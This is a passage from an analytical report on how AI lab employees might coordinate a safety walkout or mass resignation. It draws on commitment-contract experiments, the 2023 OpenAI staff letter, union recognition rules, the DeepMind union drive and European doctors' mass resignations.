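It is less clear how much of this effect came from the deposits. Only 21 of the 83 signers passed the later test. Those 21 were 2.7% of everyone offered the contract, so the signers alone can't easily explain an effect of 3.4 percentage points or more. Some of the effect may be luck, or the offer may have encouraged people to quit even if they turned the contract down, a possibility Giné and colleagues also raise. Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts, and Zinman advised it.

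About two-thirds of the signers failed the test at six months. They had deposited an average of 277 pesos (about $5.50), compared with 1,080 pesos for those who passed. This suggests that if employees could choose their own deposits, those most likely to break their word would put down the least. It doesn't prove that larger deposits work better, because the smokers chose how much to deposit.

The average deposit was about 20% of a participant's monthly income, but the smokers who signed and then failed lost only about 10% of their monthly income on average. For an employee who earns $400,000 a year, those shares would be about $6,700 and $3,400. A $10,000 deposit would be about three times that average loss, relative to income.

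Quitting smoking is different from quitting a job, however. A smoker who signs wants to stop for her own sake and benefits even if nobody else quits. The deposit helps her resist a craving she already regrets. An employee who decides to keep her stock may have no regrets, and whether her sacrifice achieves anything depends on hundreds of other people. Resigning is easier in one respect, because it can be done in an afternoon, while a smoker has to resist cigarettes every day.

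### What a court could do

Signers could make the pledge a legal contract with one another, but a court would be unlikely to force anyone to keep it. Courts in the United States and England almost never order a person to do a job, partly because this comes close to forced labour and partly because a judge can't supervise the work. If someone has promised to work for only one employer, a court will sometimes forbid her from working for a rival. An order to stop doing a lawful job would be much stranger, since it would take away her income and might make her break her employment contract. California, where many lab employees work, also voids most contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession.

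The other signers could ask for damages instead, but they would have to show what loss her breach caused them. If 330 people signed and 20 stayed at work, the walkout still had enough people, so her breach may have caused the others no loss. If 200 stayed at work, the walkout would have failed even if she had kept her word.

A clause could fix in advance how much a signer owes for breaking the pledge. Courts generally enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten people into complying. A clause setting the sum at $1 million would probably fail, while one setting it at $5,000 towards colleagues' legal costs might pass. A signer could challenge the loss of a deposit on the same grounds, but she would have to sue to get her money back.

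Suing a colleague would also put the organisers' records before a court, and the lab might claim that the organisers had persuaded its staff to break their employment contracts. American unions can fine members who cross a picket line, but members can avoid the fine by resigning from the union before they return to work. A written contract is still useful, mainly because signers and the custodian can check exactly what each person promised to do and by when.

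### Why people keep promises nobody enforces

Many people keep their word even when breaking it would be profitable and safe. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) describes an experiment in which one student decided whether to trust another. A trusted student could take $14 and leave the partner with nothing, or take $10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of $12. Some could send their partners a message before that decision to trust. Of those who promised to cooperate, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who made no promise.

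Some of the students who promised would presumably have cooperated anyway. But when the researchers allowed these messages, overall cooperation rose from 44% to 67% in one version of the game and from 25% to 49% in another, so the promises probably changed behaviour. Messages from the person deciding whether to trust had no such effect. A signer may therefore feel more bound by her own promise than by her colleagues' appeals.

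Charness and Dufwenberg thought people kept promises to avoid feeling guilty about disappointing someone who expected them to cooperate. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested this by giving half the students a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so those who had received a promise from someone else still expected cooperation. Students who had made a promise cooperated 73% of the time with their original partner, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Students who had promised nothing cooperated with their original partner 52% of the time. Expectations were similar in both groups of promisers, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, also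 found that people feel a duty to keep a promise whatever the other person expects.

If employees behave like these students, a promise to specific colleagues may bind them more than a signature on a website. The organisers could ask signers to make their promise to one another in groups of ten, but an infiltrator could then identify the other nine members of a group before the pledge reached its threshold.

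People in these studies had very little to gain by breaking a promise. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment with students, breaking one was worth $4, while a signer with $1 million of unvested stock stands to lose 250,000 times as much by resigning. Stone and Stremitzer (2019) warn in *Norm-Based Enforcement of Promises* that it is unclear whether promises alone create much commitment when the stakes are high.

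### Reputation, secrecy and excuses

Reputation could add to the pressure of conscience. AI research is a small field in which people may hire, review and work with the same colleagues for years. Stone and Stremitzer asked people to imagine watching someone break a promise and being able to pay to punish them. Their motives for punishing resembled people's motives for keeping promises, which suggests that colleagues might shun a signer who stayed at work. But participants spent no money on these imagined punishments, and a real colleague might hesitate to turn down a talented applicant over a broken pledge.

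Experiments disagree about how much it matters whether others can see what a person does. *Do People Keep Socially Unverifiable Promises?* (Deck, Servátka and Tucker, 2011) found no evidence that communication or stricter anonymity changed overall cooperation, partly because so many people cooperated anyway. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (Grubiak, 2025) found a large effect when people had a good excuse. Pairs of students could promise to choose £6 each instead of £10 for one and nothing for the other. They had to finish a counting task to earn the right to choose, and if the computer interrupted them first, it picked one of the two outcomes at random.

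Among students who had exchanged promises, 24% broke them when they had so much time that nobody could plausibly blame the computer. The share was 51% when an interruption could come at any moment, so that partners couldn't tell whether the student or the computer had made the choice. The groups were small, with 33 and 45 decisions, but the difference is large. About half the students still kept their promises when their partners couldn't tell, and Grubiak found no sign that people worked slowly in the hope of an interruption.

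A vague red line gives signers a similar excuse. Even if the line is clear, they can say that the lab has already fixed the problem or that their own project counts as safety work. A dated ruling from a panel and a list of the teams that must stop work would remove many of these excuses.

Secrecy also makes reputation a weaker reason to keep the promise. While the names are secret, a signer can withdraw without anyone thinking less of her. After the website publishes the names, people know who promised but not who stopped work. The organisers could publish that too, but doing so would give the lab a list of strikers. Managers may also see a signer who stays at work as loyal, so breaking her promise could help her career at the lab while damaging her reputation among the colleagues who walked out.

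### Making it cheaper to act

Paying a signer $10,000 for stopping work gives her as much incentive to stop on the day as taking a $10,000 deposit from her for staying. But the payment makes her more willing to sign, whereas the deposit makes her less willing. Payments are harder to fund, because somebody has to find $3 million to pay 300 people, while deposits cost a sponsor very little.

The May 2026 proposal acknowledged that some employees couldn't afford to go without income during a walkout, and asked readers what support would help. Replacing two months' pay for 300 people who each earn $400,000 a year would cost $20 million. If the lab dismissed 30 of them and each lost $1 million of unvested stock, replacing that stock would cost another $30 million. If all 300 resigned, replacing the stock alone would cost $300 million at the same loss per person.

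A cheaper option is to insure signers against a failed walkout. Suppose a fund promises $100,000 to everyone who stops work if too few others do. Each person's loss from a failed walkout falls from $150,000 to $50,000, and the researcher needs to be only 45% sure, rather than 71%, that enough colleagues will join her. The fund would owe at most $29.9 million, if 299 people stopped work, and nothing if 300 or more did. A custodian would have to hold the money in advance, since signers couldn't rely on a donor who might change his mind.

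Payments would make the signers' sacrifice look smaller, and a lab might say that a donor had bought the strike, especially if the donor owned shares in a rival. A legal fund would attract less suspicion because it pays only for advice and for challenging dismissals. Neither would be enough for someone whose visa depends on her job, who would also need a firm offer from another employer that could sponsor her in time.

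A lab could provide some of this support itself. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong post, argues that if a company pauses, its capabilities researchers might ignore the pause or take their skills to a competitor. The post therefore recommends giving them early warning, other projects or several years of paid leave. Signers could include these measures in their demands, because the measures would also reduce opposition from colleagues who don't want to stop.

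The organisers can also reduce the risk without raising any money by starting with a one-day stoppage. This would cost an employee on $400,000 a year about $1,500 in pay. Everyone would stop at the same hour on a Monday, so that nobody could wait to see who else went, and would privately confirm that they had stopped. The organisers would announce the total that evening. If fewer than 300 people had stopped, the pledge would end and everyone could return to work on Tuesday, although their managers might by then know who they were. If at least 300 had stopped, they would know how many colleagues had kept their word before deciding whether to stay out on Tuesday.

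## What does the 2023 threat by OpenAI's staff to leave show?

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together, and the board gave in the next day. The signers put down no deposits, made no contract with one another and used their real names. But they had unusually little to lose by making the threat, and by the end refusing to sign was probably riskier than signing.

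### From the dismissal to the settlement

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Brockman and three senior researchers quit the same day, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. On Saturday night most employees publicly declared support for the two men, in what the newsletter SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". On Sunday the board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Soon after midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join his company (The Information, 2023).

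The staff's letter came out on Monday morning. In it, Murati, Lightcap and colleagues told the directors that the board was incapable of overseeing OpenAI and had never given written evidence for its allegations. The threat is in two sentences that don't quite match. In the first, the signers say they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new group at Microsoft. In the second, they say they "will take this step imminently" unless every current director resigns, the board appoints two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman get their positions back. They set no deadline, and a signer who stayed after the board refused could have pointed to the word "may".

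Counts of the signatures range from 500 to 747, mainly because reporters counted at different hours. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* put the total at around 500 at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. In between, Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported nearly 600. The Decoder (2023) cited a count of about 650 from Lilian Weng, a senior signer, and later raised the figure to 730. One surviving copy of the letter has 667 numbered names, but two may be the full name and nickname of one person. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still gave "at least 725" on Tuesday, presumably from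 an earlier list.

Reporters also disagreed about the size of the staff. Fortune (2023) put it at about 700, so its early count of 500 signers was 71% of the staff. With a staff of 770, the share would be 65%. The difference hardly mattered by Monday night, when 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed.

The board reinstated Altman late on Tuesday, but the signers did not get everything they had demanded. Bret Taylor, whom the letter had suggested as a director, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, although the signers had wanted him out, and Taylor (2023) wrote at the end of the month that he was excited to work with Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct. Read literally, the letter still called for everyone to resign, because D'Angelo had not.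 But the staff treated the dispute as over, and evidently cared most about getting Altman back.

### A threat with no peer threshold

The letter had a conduct condition but no peer condition. Each signer threatened to leave if the directors refused the demands, regardless of how many colleagues signed.

The visible count of signatures gave most signers the same assurance as a formal threshold would have. Someone who hesitated until Monday afternoon could see that hundreds of colleagues had already signed, so she had little reason to fear being fired alone. Employees had also watched one another declare support on Saturday night, so their views were nearly common knowledge before anyone asked them to sign.

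The earliest signers had fewer signatures to rely on, but they were best placed to go first. The list begins with Murati, Brad Lightcap (the chief operating officer) and Jason Kwon (the chief strategy officer). An engineer who signed below them was agreeing with her managers, so she had much less to fear than an employee who signs a pledge that her managers oppose.

As more employees signed, the risk shifted from those who had signed to those who hadn't. Once 747 names were public, anyone with a staff directory could identify the remaining 23 employees, who would be in an awkward position if Altman returned. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support him.

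Other accounts describe pressure to sign. The technology site Wccftech, relaying a Business Insider report from the following month, wrote that some employees had felt it. That evidence is second-hand and the employees are anonymous, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused to sign, has described the same pressure under his own name. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter didn't call for the new board to be independent. (The signers did ask for two independent directors, so he presumably wanted a stronger guarantee.) OpenAI later fired him, and thezvi suspected that his refusal to sign had counted against him.

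Other people signed because they meant it. Chelsea Voss (2023), an engineer on the list, wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again" in her four years at the company. We can't tell from the signatures how many colleagues felt as she did. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati, who signed first, has since testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her, though she wanted him to remain chief executive. Ilya Sutskever's name is twelfth on the letter, even though it demanded his own resignation. He was one of the directors and played a major part in the dismissal. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports his testimony that he had spent months gathering evidence beforehand.

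### Why signing was cheap

Microsoft had told the staff that it had a job for every one of them. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, confirmed this publicly, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft employees angered by plans to hire OpenAI staff*. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also tried to recruit them. A signer could therefore expect a salary, and work for Altman on much the same research, within weeks of resigning.

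Employees also stood to lose money if they did nothing. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. After Altman's dismissal, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, by Clark, Holmes and Victor, reported that the deal was in doubt. In a passage of the article quoted by The Loadstar, three former employees who had planned to sell said they now expected no sale or a lower price. When Altman returned, the sale was again expected to go ahead. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, by Heeter and Clark, put its size at up to $1 billion or conceivably more. If current staff had sold all of that $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, though other shareholders could sell too and some employees must have owned far more than others.

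Thrive may have encouraged staff to link the deal to Altman's return. The newsletter writer ope1, in *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, cites a later investigation by the journalists Farrow and Marantz, who found that Thrive had implied it would complete the deal only if Altman came back. Fortune's reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Employees who join a walkout usually put their stock at risk, but this letter was the staff's best chance of selling theirs.

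Leaving would have been much more expensive for employees than threatening to leave. Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider report puts typical equity packages at $2 million over four years. Microsoft had promised to match employees' pay, but only verbally, and some of them doubted that it would. The signers had almost nothing to lose by making the threat, and they had good reason to expect that it would work.

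The company's leaders had their own reasons to encourage the threat. Murati testified in 2026 that she had feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian account of her testimony, reports that rallying employees around Microsoft and Salesforce became a key part of her plan to hold the company together. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which the executives also threatened to quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

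The dispute was also settled less than five days after the dismissal, and most of the signatures came on a single day. The board had no time to identify wavering employees, offer them bonuses or hire replacements. Employees had little time to ask what a job at Microsoft would be like.

### What nobody found out

Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left, because the board never made them choose. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* says one former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". This is only one person's view, but it fits reports that most of the 747 didn't want to work for Microsoft. Brockman and the three researchers who quit on Friday showed that some people would leave, but none of them waited for a threshold number of colleagues to join them.

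So many employees signed the letter that the directors could doubt most of them would leave and still expect to lose much of the staff. If only 30% of the signers had followed through, OpenAI would have lost 224 people, or 29% of its staff. If 300 people at a lab of 1,000 signed a pledge, the same rate would mean losing 90 people, or 9%. The letter's success is therefore weak evidence that a smaller group could succeed with the same rate of follow-through.

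The threat is even weaker evidence that employees would threaten to leave in order to slow AI development. The signers wanted to restore the company's leadership and keep the company intact. One of their complaints was that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The staff used their leverage against the people whose job was to restrain the company, and three directors who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats (Fortune, 2024).

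The signers may still have cared about safety. The surviving copy of the letter lists John Schulman, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Pamela Mishkin, who announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in 2026. But in 2023 the signers sided with OpenAI's executives and investors against four directors, one of whom changed sides. If employees demanded a slowdown, executives and investors would probably both oppose them.

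### Which advantages could organisers reproduce?

The table compares the letter with a pledge along the lines of the LessWrong proposal of May 2026.

| Condition | OpenAI, November 2023 | Cross-lab safety pledge | Could organisers reproduce the advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant pool | About 770 people at one company | Thousands of people at up to seven labs | Only by starting with one lab |
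| Trigger | The board refuses a stated demand | Enough people sign at each lab, perhaps with a red line too | Yes, by naming a demand and the people who can grant it |
| Assurance that others will join | Colleagues see hundreds of names within a day | Names stay secret, perhaps for months | Yes, if everyone signs within a few days |
| Pledged action | Do similar work at Microsoft | Stop advancing AI models | No |
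| Signers' money | Success rescues a share sale | Success costs them pay and perhaps stock | Partly, with outside funding |
| Senior support | Top executives sign first | Executives are the likely opponents | Partly, through well-known researchers |
| Power to concede | The board can reinstate one man overnight | A lab may refuse to slow down alone | Yes for a single safeguard, hardly for a general slowdown |

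Speed is probably the most useful advantage for organisers to copy. They could write the demand in advance, agree on who would negotiate and ask 20 senior researchers to be ready to sign first. After an event as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in, they would open the letter for 48 hours, with the names public from the start. They wouldn't have to guard a secret list for months, and signers would decide while the event was fresh. If only 40 people signed, though, management would know all their names, so the first signers should be the people the lab would find hardest to punish.

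The organisers would also need to decide what outcome they would accept. In 2023, Altman's return ended the dispute even though the board met only part of the staff's demand. A demand for "adequate safeguards" has no such obvious end point, so the letter should name two or three negotiators with authority to accept a partial concession.

Of the advantages OpenAI's staff had, Microsoft's offer to hire them is the one that organisers of a safety pledge should least want to copy. A company willing to hire 700 AI researchers at once would almost certainly want them to continue the work the pledge is meant to stop.

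## What do union cards, strike votes and mass resignations show?

OpenAI's staff improvised their threat over a weekend, but unions have written rules for turning private support into joint action, and employees at Google DeepMind are already using them. Under these rules, people commit in stages, first saying privately that they want a union, then voting in secret, and only later deciding whether to stop work.

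### Cards and elections in the United States

An American union drive usually begins with employees signing cards that authorise the union to bargain for them. Once 30% of the proposed group have signed, the union can ask the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, to hold a secret ballot. The Board checks the cards without showing them to the employer. If the union gets more than half of the votes cast, the employer must bargain in good faith with the union, which represents the whole group, including those who voted no.

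Like an assurance contract, union cards have no legal force until enough people sign. In a group of 1,000 employees, an election becomes possible once 300 have signed. But signing doesn't commit anyone to strike, or even to vote for the union. If the union wins, the employer takes on a new legal duty, which doesn't depend on whether each supporter is brave enough to act.

Organisers often wait until 60% or 70% have signed, partly because the employer can dispute who belongs in the group. If 300 of 800 researchers have signed and the Board adds 400 other employees whom nobody has approached, the share falls from 37.5% to 25% and the union can't get its election. Some supporters also change their minds once management starts campaigning. If 600 people in a group of 1,000 sign cards, but 100 of them vote against the union along with everyone who didn't sign, the vote is tied at 500 each and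 the union loses.

Frank McCulloch, then the Board's chairman, reported in 1962 that unions with cards from 30% to 50% of employees had won 11 of 58 elections. Those with 50% to 70% won 42 of 87, just under half, and those with more than 70% won 42 of 57. In a 1984 study, the law professor Laura Cooper found that a union didn't have an even chance of winning until about 62.5% of employees had signed. These results are old, and American unions have won well over half of their elections in recent years, perhaps because they are choosier about when to ask for one. The results still suggest that a bare majority of signatures is weak evidence of majority support, even when the next step is only a secret vote. The organisers of a walkout should expect to lose more of their signers than a union does before a vote, because those signers would have to give up pay in full view of their managers.

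An employer can also recognise a union voluntarily based on its cards. The Board ruled in its 2023 Cemex decision that an employer shown cards from a majority must either recognise the union or promptly ask for an election. If the employer then breaks the law badly enough to spoil the vote, the Board can order it to bargain anyway. Employers have challenged this ruling in the federal courts, so organisers would be unwise to rely on it.

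Winning a union election may not help workers quickly. Andrias, a Columbia law professor, warns in the commentary *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that employers can delay recognition for months or years with legal challenges, and that the penalties for illegally firing organisers are very weak. American employers are also required to bargain only with their own staff. A union at OpenAI could negotiate with OpenAI but would have no right to make Anthropic negotiate, so the cross-lab strike that Alexander proposed would need an arrangement outside this system.

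### Recognition in Britain

In Britain, a union that wants to negotiate for a group of workers first asks the employer to recognise it. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win from 6 April 2026, as the Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) explains. The union must still show that 10% of the group are members, but it no longer has to show that a majority would probably support recognition. It also now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, whereas before, the yes votes also had to amount to at least 40% of the group.

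In an office of 1,200 people, the union now needs 120 members to apply. The old rules also required at least 480 yes votes. Now, if 600 people vote, 301 yes votes are enough, which is just over a quarter of the office.

Many applications never reach a ballot. In the year to March 2026, the Committee received 76 applications for recognition and held 11 ballots. It recognised unions without a ballot in 16 cases, which it can do when most of the group are already members. Nineteen cases ended in voluntary agreements.

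Making a ballot easier to get doesn't make it easier to win. In November 2026, staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, voted on recognising a union. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports that turnout was 93.2%. Multiplayer.it's *I dipendenti britannici di Rockstar Games hanno votato contro l'accordo di sindacalizzazione*, an Italian report, says 1,544 people voted. That means about 381 supported the union and 1,163 opposed it. The 381 supporters would have won if only 300 opponents had voted. They were about 23% of the eligible staff, more than twice the membership share a union needs to apply to the Committee.

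Rockstar's staff are the closest recent comparison for DeepMind's, since they are also skilled technology workers voting in Britain in late 2026. But the comparison is loose, because the Rockstar vote coincided with the launch of Grand Theft Auto VI, which may have made staff feel unusually loyal, and came a year after the company dismissed 31 union members. Neither side published the union's membership before the vote, so it is unclear whether the union lost supporters or never had more than a quarter of the staff.

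### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori says in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that DeepMind's London office had no organised staff movement in 2024. She joined the union drive after a colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with it. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the office against military uses of AI. Two months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although more than 600 employees had asked it not to.

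In early May, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition. Nolan (2026) makes clear in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that the ballot was of union members, not all staff, and a company spokesperson told her there had been no vote to unionise. The union's request covered around 1,000 people attached to the London office, but it published only the percentage, not the number who voted. If 120 members had voted, 98% would be about 118 people, or 12% of those covered, but the real number could be much higher or lower.

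The members wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI. In February 2025, Google had dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and the members wanted it restored. Their other two demands were the independent ethics body and the individual right to refuse projects.

Accounts of the "research strikes" differ. Nolan reports that the union said its wider campaign included them. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says that DeepMind staff around the world were considering them. The second account is probably more accurate, because Liguori regretted in October that staff hadn't gone on strike, which suggests that no research strike had taken place.

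The letter to management gave Google ten working days to recognise CWU and another union, Unite, or agree to mediated talks. Google replied on 19 May. It rejected voluntary recognition but offered to continue discussions through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) called this a standard next step. Reuters reported that the offer opened a 20-working-day window for talks, which both sides could agree to extend, and delayed any application to the Central Arbitration Committee.

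CWU expected the talks to lead to a ballot of all staff within months. By 1 December 2026, nearly seven months after the members' vote, the ballot had not taken place, and the group it would cover had grown to 1,200 people. The two anonymous union supporters who spoke to Steinhorn said that managers had at first called unions undemocratic but had since been reluctant to oppose this one strongly, especially after the publicity around Liguori's resignation. Both supporters wanted the union to win, so their account of managers' reluctance may be optimistic.

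The delay isn't unusual. CWU applied in May 2025 for recognition at a single Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) rejected the application in June 2026. A union can wait that long when it is negotiating over pay, but the process is too slow for employees worried about a model that their lab will finish training in three months.

Even if the union wins, it may not get the right its supporters most want, which is to refuse work on ethical grounds. When the Committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Google has argued that these subjects don't include ethical refusals, and it seems to be right. A voluntary agreement can cover more. The deal Rockstar's staff rejected would have given them consultation rights on layoffs and the use of generative AI. DeepMind's union could ask for something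 similar, but it would need enough staff support to make Google want to agree.

Since 30 October 2026, British unions have also had a right of access to workplaces. Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold sessions in its offices, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement covers about 7,000 staff but not DeepMind, for which the parties expected a separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which cites The Guardian. Someone collecting signatures for a pledge has no right of access and would have to find employees through friends, social media or events outside the office.

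### What a strike vote commits people to

A vote for a strike gives a union's negotiators permission to call one. They can then use the result in talks and decide later whether to call the strike. Under the LessWrong pledge of May 2026, by contrast, signers would have to stop work as soon as enough of them had signed.

A strike vote also shows the employer and the members, at the same moment, how many people support a strike. Even a member who dreads striking has a good reason to vote yes, because a large majority may persuade the employer to settle. Such votes therefore overstate how many people want to strike, and the percentage is a poor guide to what happens next.

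| Vote | In favour | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2017 | 96% | Settlement without a strike |
| Film and television crews, 2021 | 98% | Settlement without a strike |
| UPS drivers and warehouse staff, 2023 | 97% | Settlement without a strike |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 98% | Strike of 148 days |
| Car workers at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, 2023 | 97% | Strike of about six weeks |

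These are well-known disputes, not a random sample, so we can't conclude that two in five strike votes lead to a strike. US official statistics count large strikes but not the votes that authorise them, which makes a national rate hard to calculate. British researchers have generally found that most successful strike ballots end in a settlement. Members may therefore get what they wanted from a strike vote without striking.

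American unions mostly set their own rules for strike votes, but in Britain the law sets them, and the Employment Rights Act has relaxed several. A strike mandate now lasts 12 months instead of six, and a union has to give the employer ten days' notice of action instead of 14. The Act also removed the requirement that 40% of everyone entitled to vote support a strike in important public services such as hospitals and schools. It repeals the rule that at least half of eligible members must vote, but the repeal takes effect only when ministers bring it into force, which they planned to do alongside electronic voting. Organisers would therefore need to check which rule applies on the day they open a ballot.

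Under the turnout rule, votes against a strike can help to authorise it. In spring 2026, university staff in Sheffield voted for a strike by 67.6% on a turnout of 50.44%, according to Sheffield UCU's *Industrial action ballot result* (2026). For every 1,000 members, about 504 voted and 341 supported the strike. If five of the 163 opponents had not voted, turnout would have fallen below half and the union would have had no mandate. A pledge avoids this problem by counting only the people who sign, as the old 40% rule did by counting only yes votes.

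British law would also make it hard for DeepMind staff to hide a research strike from managers, as they had considered doing. A union that wants legal protection has to ballot its members and give the employer written notice before the action starts. The law does not protect a strike in sympathy with workers at another company either.

### Nurses and doctors who resigned together

In three European disputes, thousands of medical staff handed in their notice, saying they would leave on a fixed date unless the authorities agreed to their demands.

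| | Finnish nurses, 2007 | Czech doctors, 2011 | Slovak doctors, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 12,800 | About 3,800 | About 2,400 |
| Share of workforce | About a tenth of their union's members | A fifth to a quarter of hospital doctors | About a third of hospital doctors |
| Deadline | 19 November | 1 March | 1 December |
| Government response | A law to force nurses to work if patients were in danger | Plans to move patients to fewer hospitals | A state of emergency at more than a dozen hospitals |
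| Outcome | Pay rises of 22% to 28% over about four years | Rises of 5,000 to 8,000 crowns a month, with more promised | Pay rises in stages, and a halt to a hospital reform |
| Departures | Very few, if any | Few, because most withdrew their notice | Some stayed away for several days, then most returned |

The Finnish nurses' union, Tehy, was negotiating with the organisation that represents local-government employers. One of the governing parties had promised nurses higher pay during that year's election campaign, which made it hard for ministers to call the demand unreasonable. Parliament still passed a temporary law that let officials order nurses back to work, including those who had resigned. The two sides reached a settlement on the day of the deadline.

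The Czech doctors called their campaign "Thank you, we're leaving". They wanted to earn between one and a half and three times the national average wage, and many could have found better-paid work in Germany or Austria. They had given notice by the end of 2010. In mid-February, about two weeks before they were due to leave, they settled with the government for much less than they had originally demanded.

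Slovak doctors copied the campaign later that year, and their government held out for longer. It declared a state of emergency just before the notices expired, so doctors who refused to work could face prosecution. Some still stayed away from work on 1 December. The union and the government reached an agreement two days later.

OpenAI's staff signed up nearly everyone, but these cases show that a group can win with a smaller share. Hospitals need a minimum number of nurses and doctors on every shift, so losing a quarter of them can close a ward within a day. An AI lab that lost a quarter of its researchers would fall behind on its next model, but its existing products might run for weeks before customers noticed. The past cases don't show how often mass resignations work, because successful threats are easier to remember than failed ones.

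Resigning in advance also helped the doctors to keep their word. A Czech doctor who gave two months' notice in December would lose her job on 1 March unless she and her hospital agreed to cancel it, so she didn't have to find the courage to quit on the day. Under the pledges proposed for AI labs, a signer who does nothing stays at work. DeepMind's staff in London could copy the doctors if their contracts have notice periods. This would be harder in the United States, where employers can usually dismiss people without notice. A lab there could accept the resignations and cut off the signers' access the same day, whereas the hospitals needed their doctors until the end of the notice period.

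### One employer and a demand it could grant

In each of the three countries, the resigning staff could settle with a single counterpart. Finland's local authorities negotiated together, and the Czech and Slovak governments controlled enough hospital funding to make a national offer. A pledge that covers seven AI labs has no such counterpart. If OpenAI offered to slow down, the signers there would have to decide whether to return to work while those at Meta stayed out, and each lab would have a reason to wait for another to give in first.

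The medical staff also had unions that could settle for less than they had asked for. When the Czech union accepted the February offer, thousands of doctors knew the campaign was over. The LessWrong proposal names no negotiator, and its signers promise to stop work for a fixed number of months whatever the labs offer. This makes the promise simple, but it gives a lab little reason to make concessions, because the signers will stay off work anyway.

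Their unions were legal bodies with members, money and an accepted role in setting pay. This didn't stop two of the three governments from using emergency powers, but it gave ministers someone to negotiate with while they threatened compulsion. An informal list of researchers at rival companies has no such standing.

Finally, the other side could grant the demand. A pay rise costs a known amount, and a government can announce one overnight without asking any other country to do the same. But a lab that slows down alone risks losing its lead.

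The Slovak doctors' second demand, that the government stop turning state hospitals into joint-stock companies, is a better model for lab employees than the pay claims. It concerned how their employer should be run, which managers in most industries would say is not for staff to decide, but the government conceded it. A demand for outside evaluators, or for the right to refuse military projects, is similar, and a single lab could grant it without waiting for its rivals. The DeepMind drive comes closest to the doctors' position because it involves one employer, a union that can negotiate and several demands that Google could meet by itself.

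A settlement also left the doctors in their jobs, so they could threaten to resign again. More than 2,000 Slovak doctors gave notice in 2022 and won another agreement. When a later government failed to honour all of it, about 3,300 gave notice in 2024, and that government settled too.

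## Do people follow through in civic threshold pledges?

Most of the nurses and doctors settled before their notice ran out, so nobody learned how many would have left. The Free State Project provides better evidence, because it reached its threshold and its signers had no employer to settle with. They had promised to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed, which happened in February 2016. Between a tenth and a third of them seem to have moved.

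### Twenty thousand libertarians

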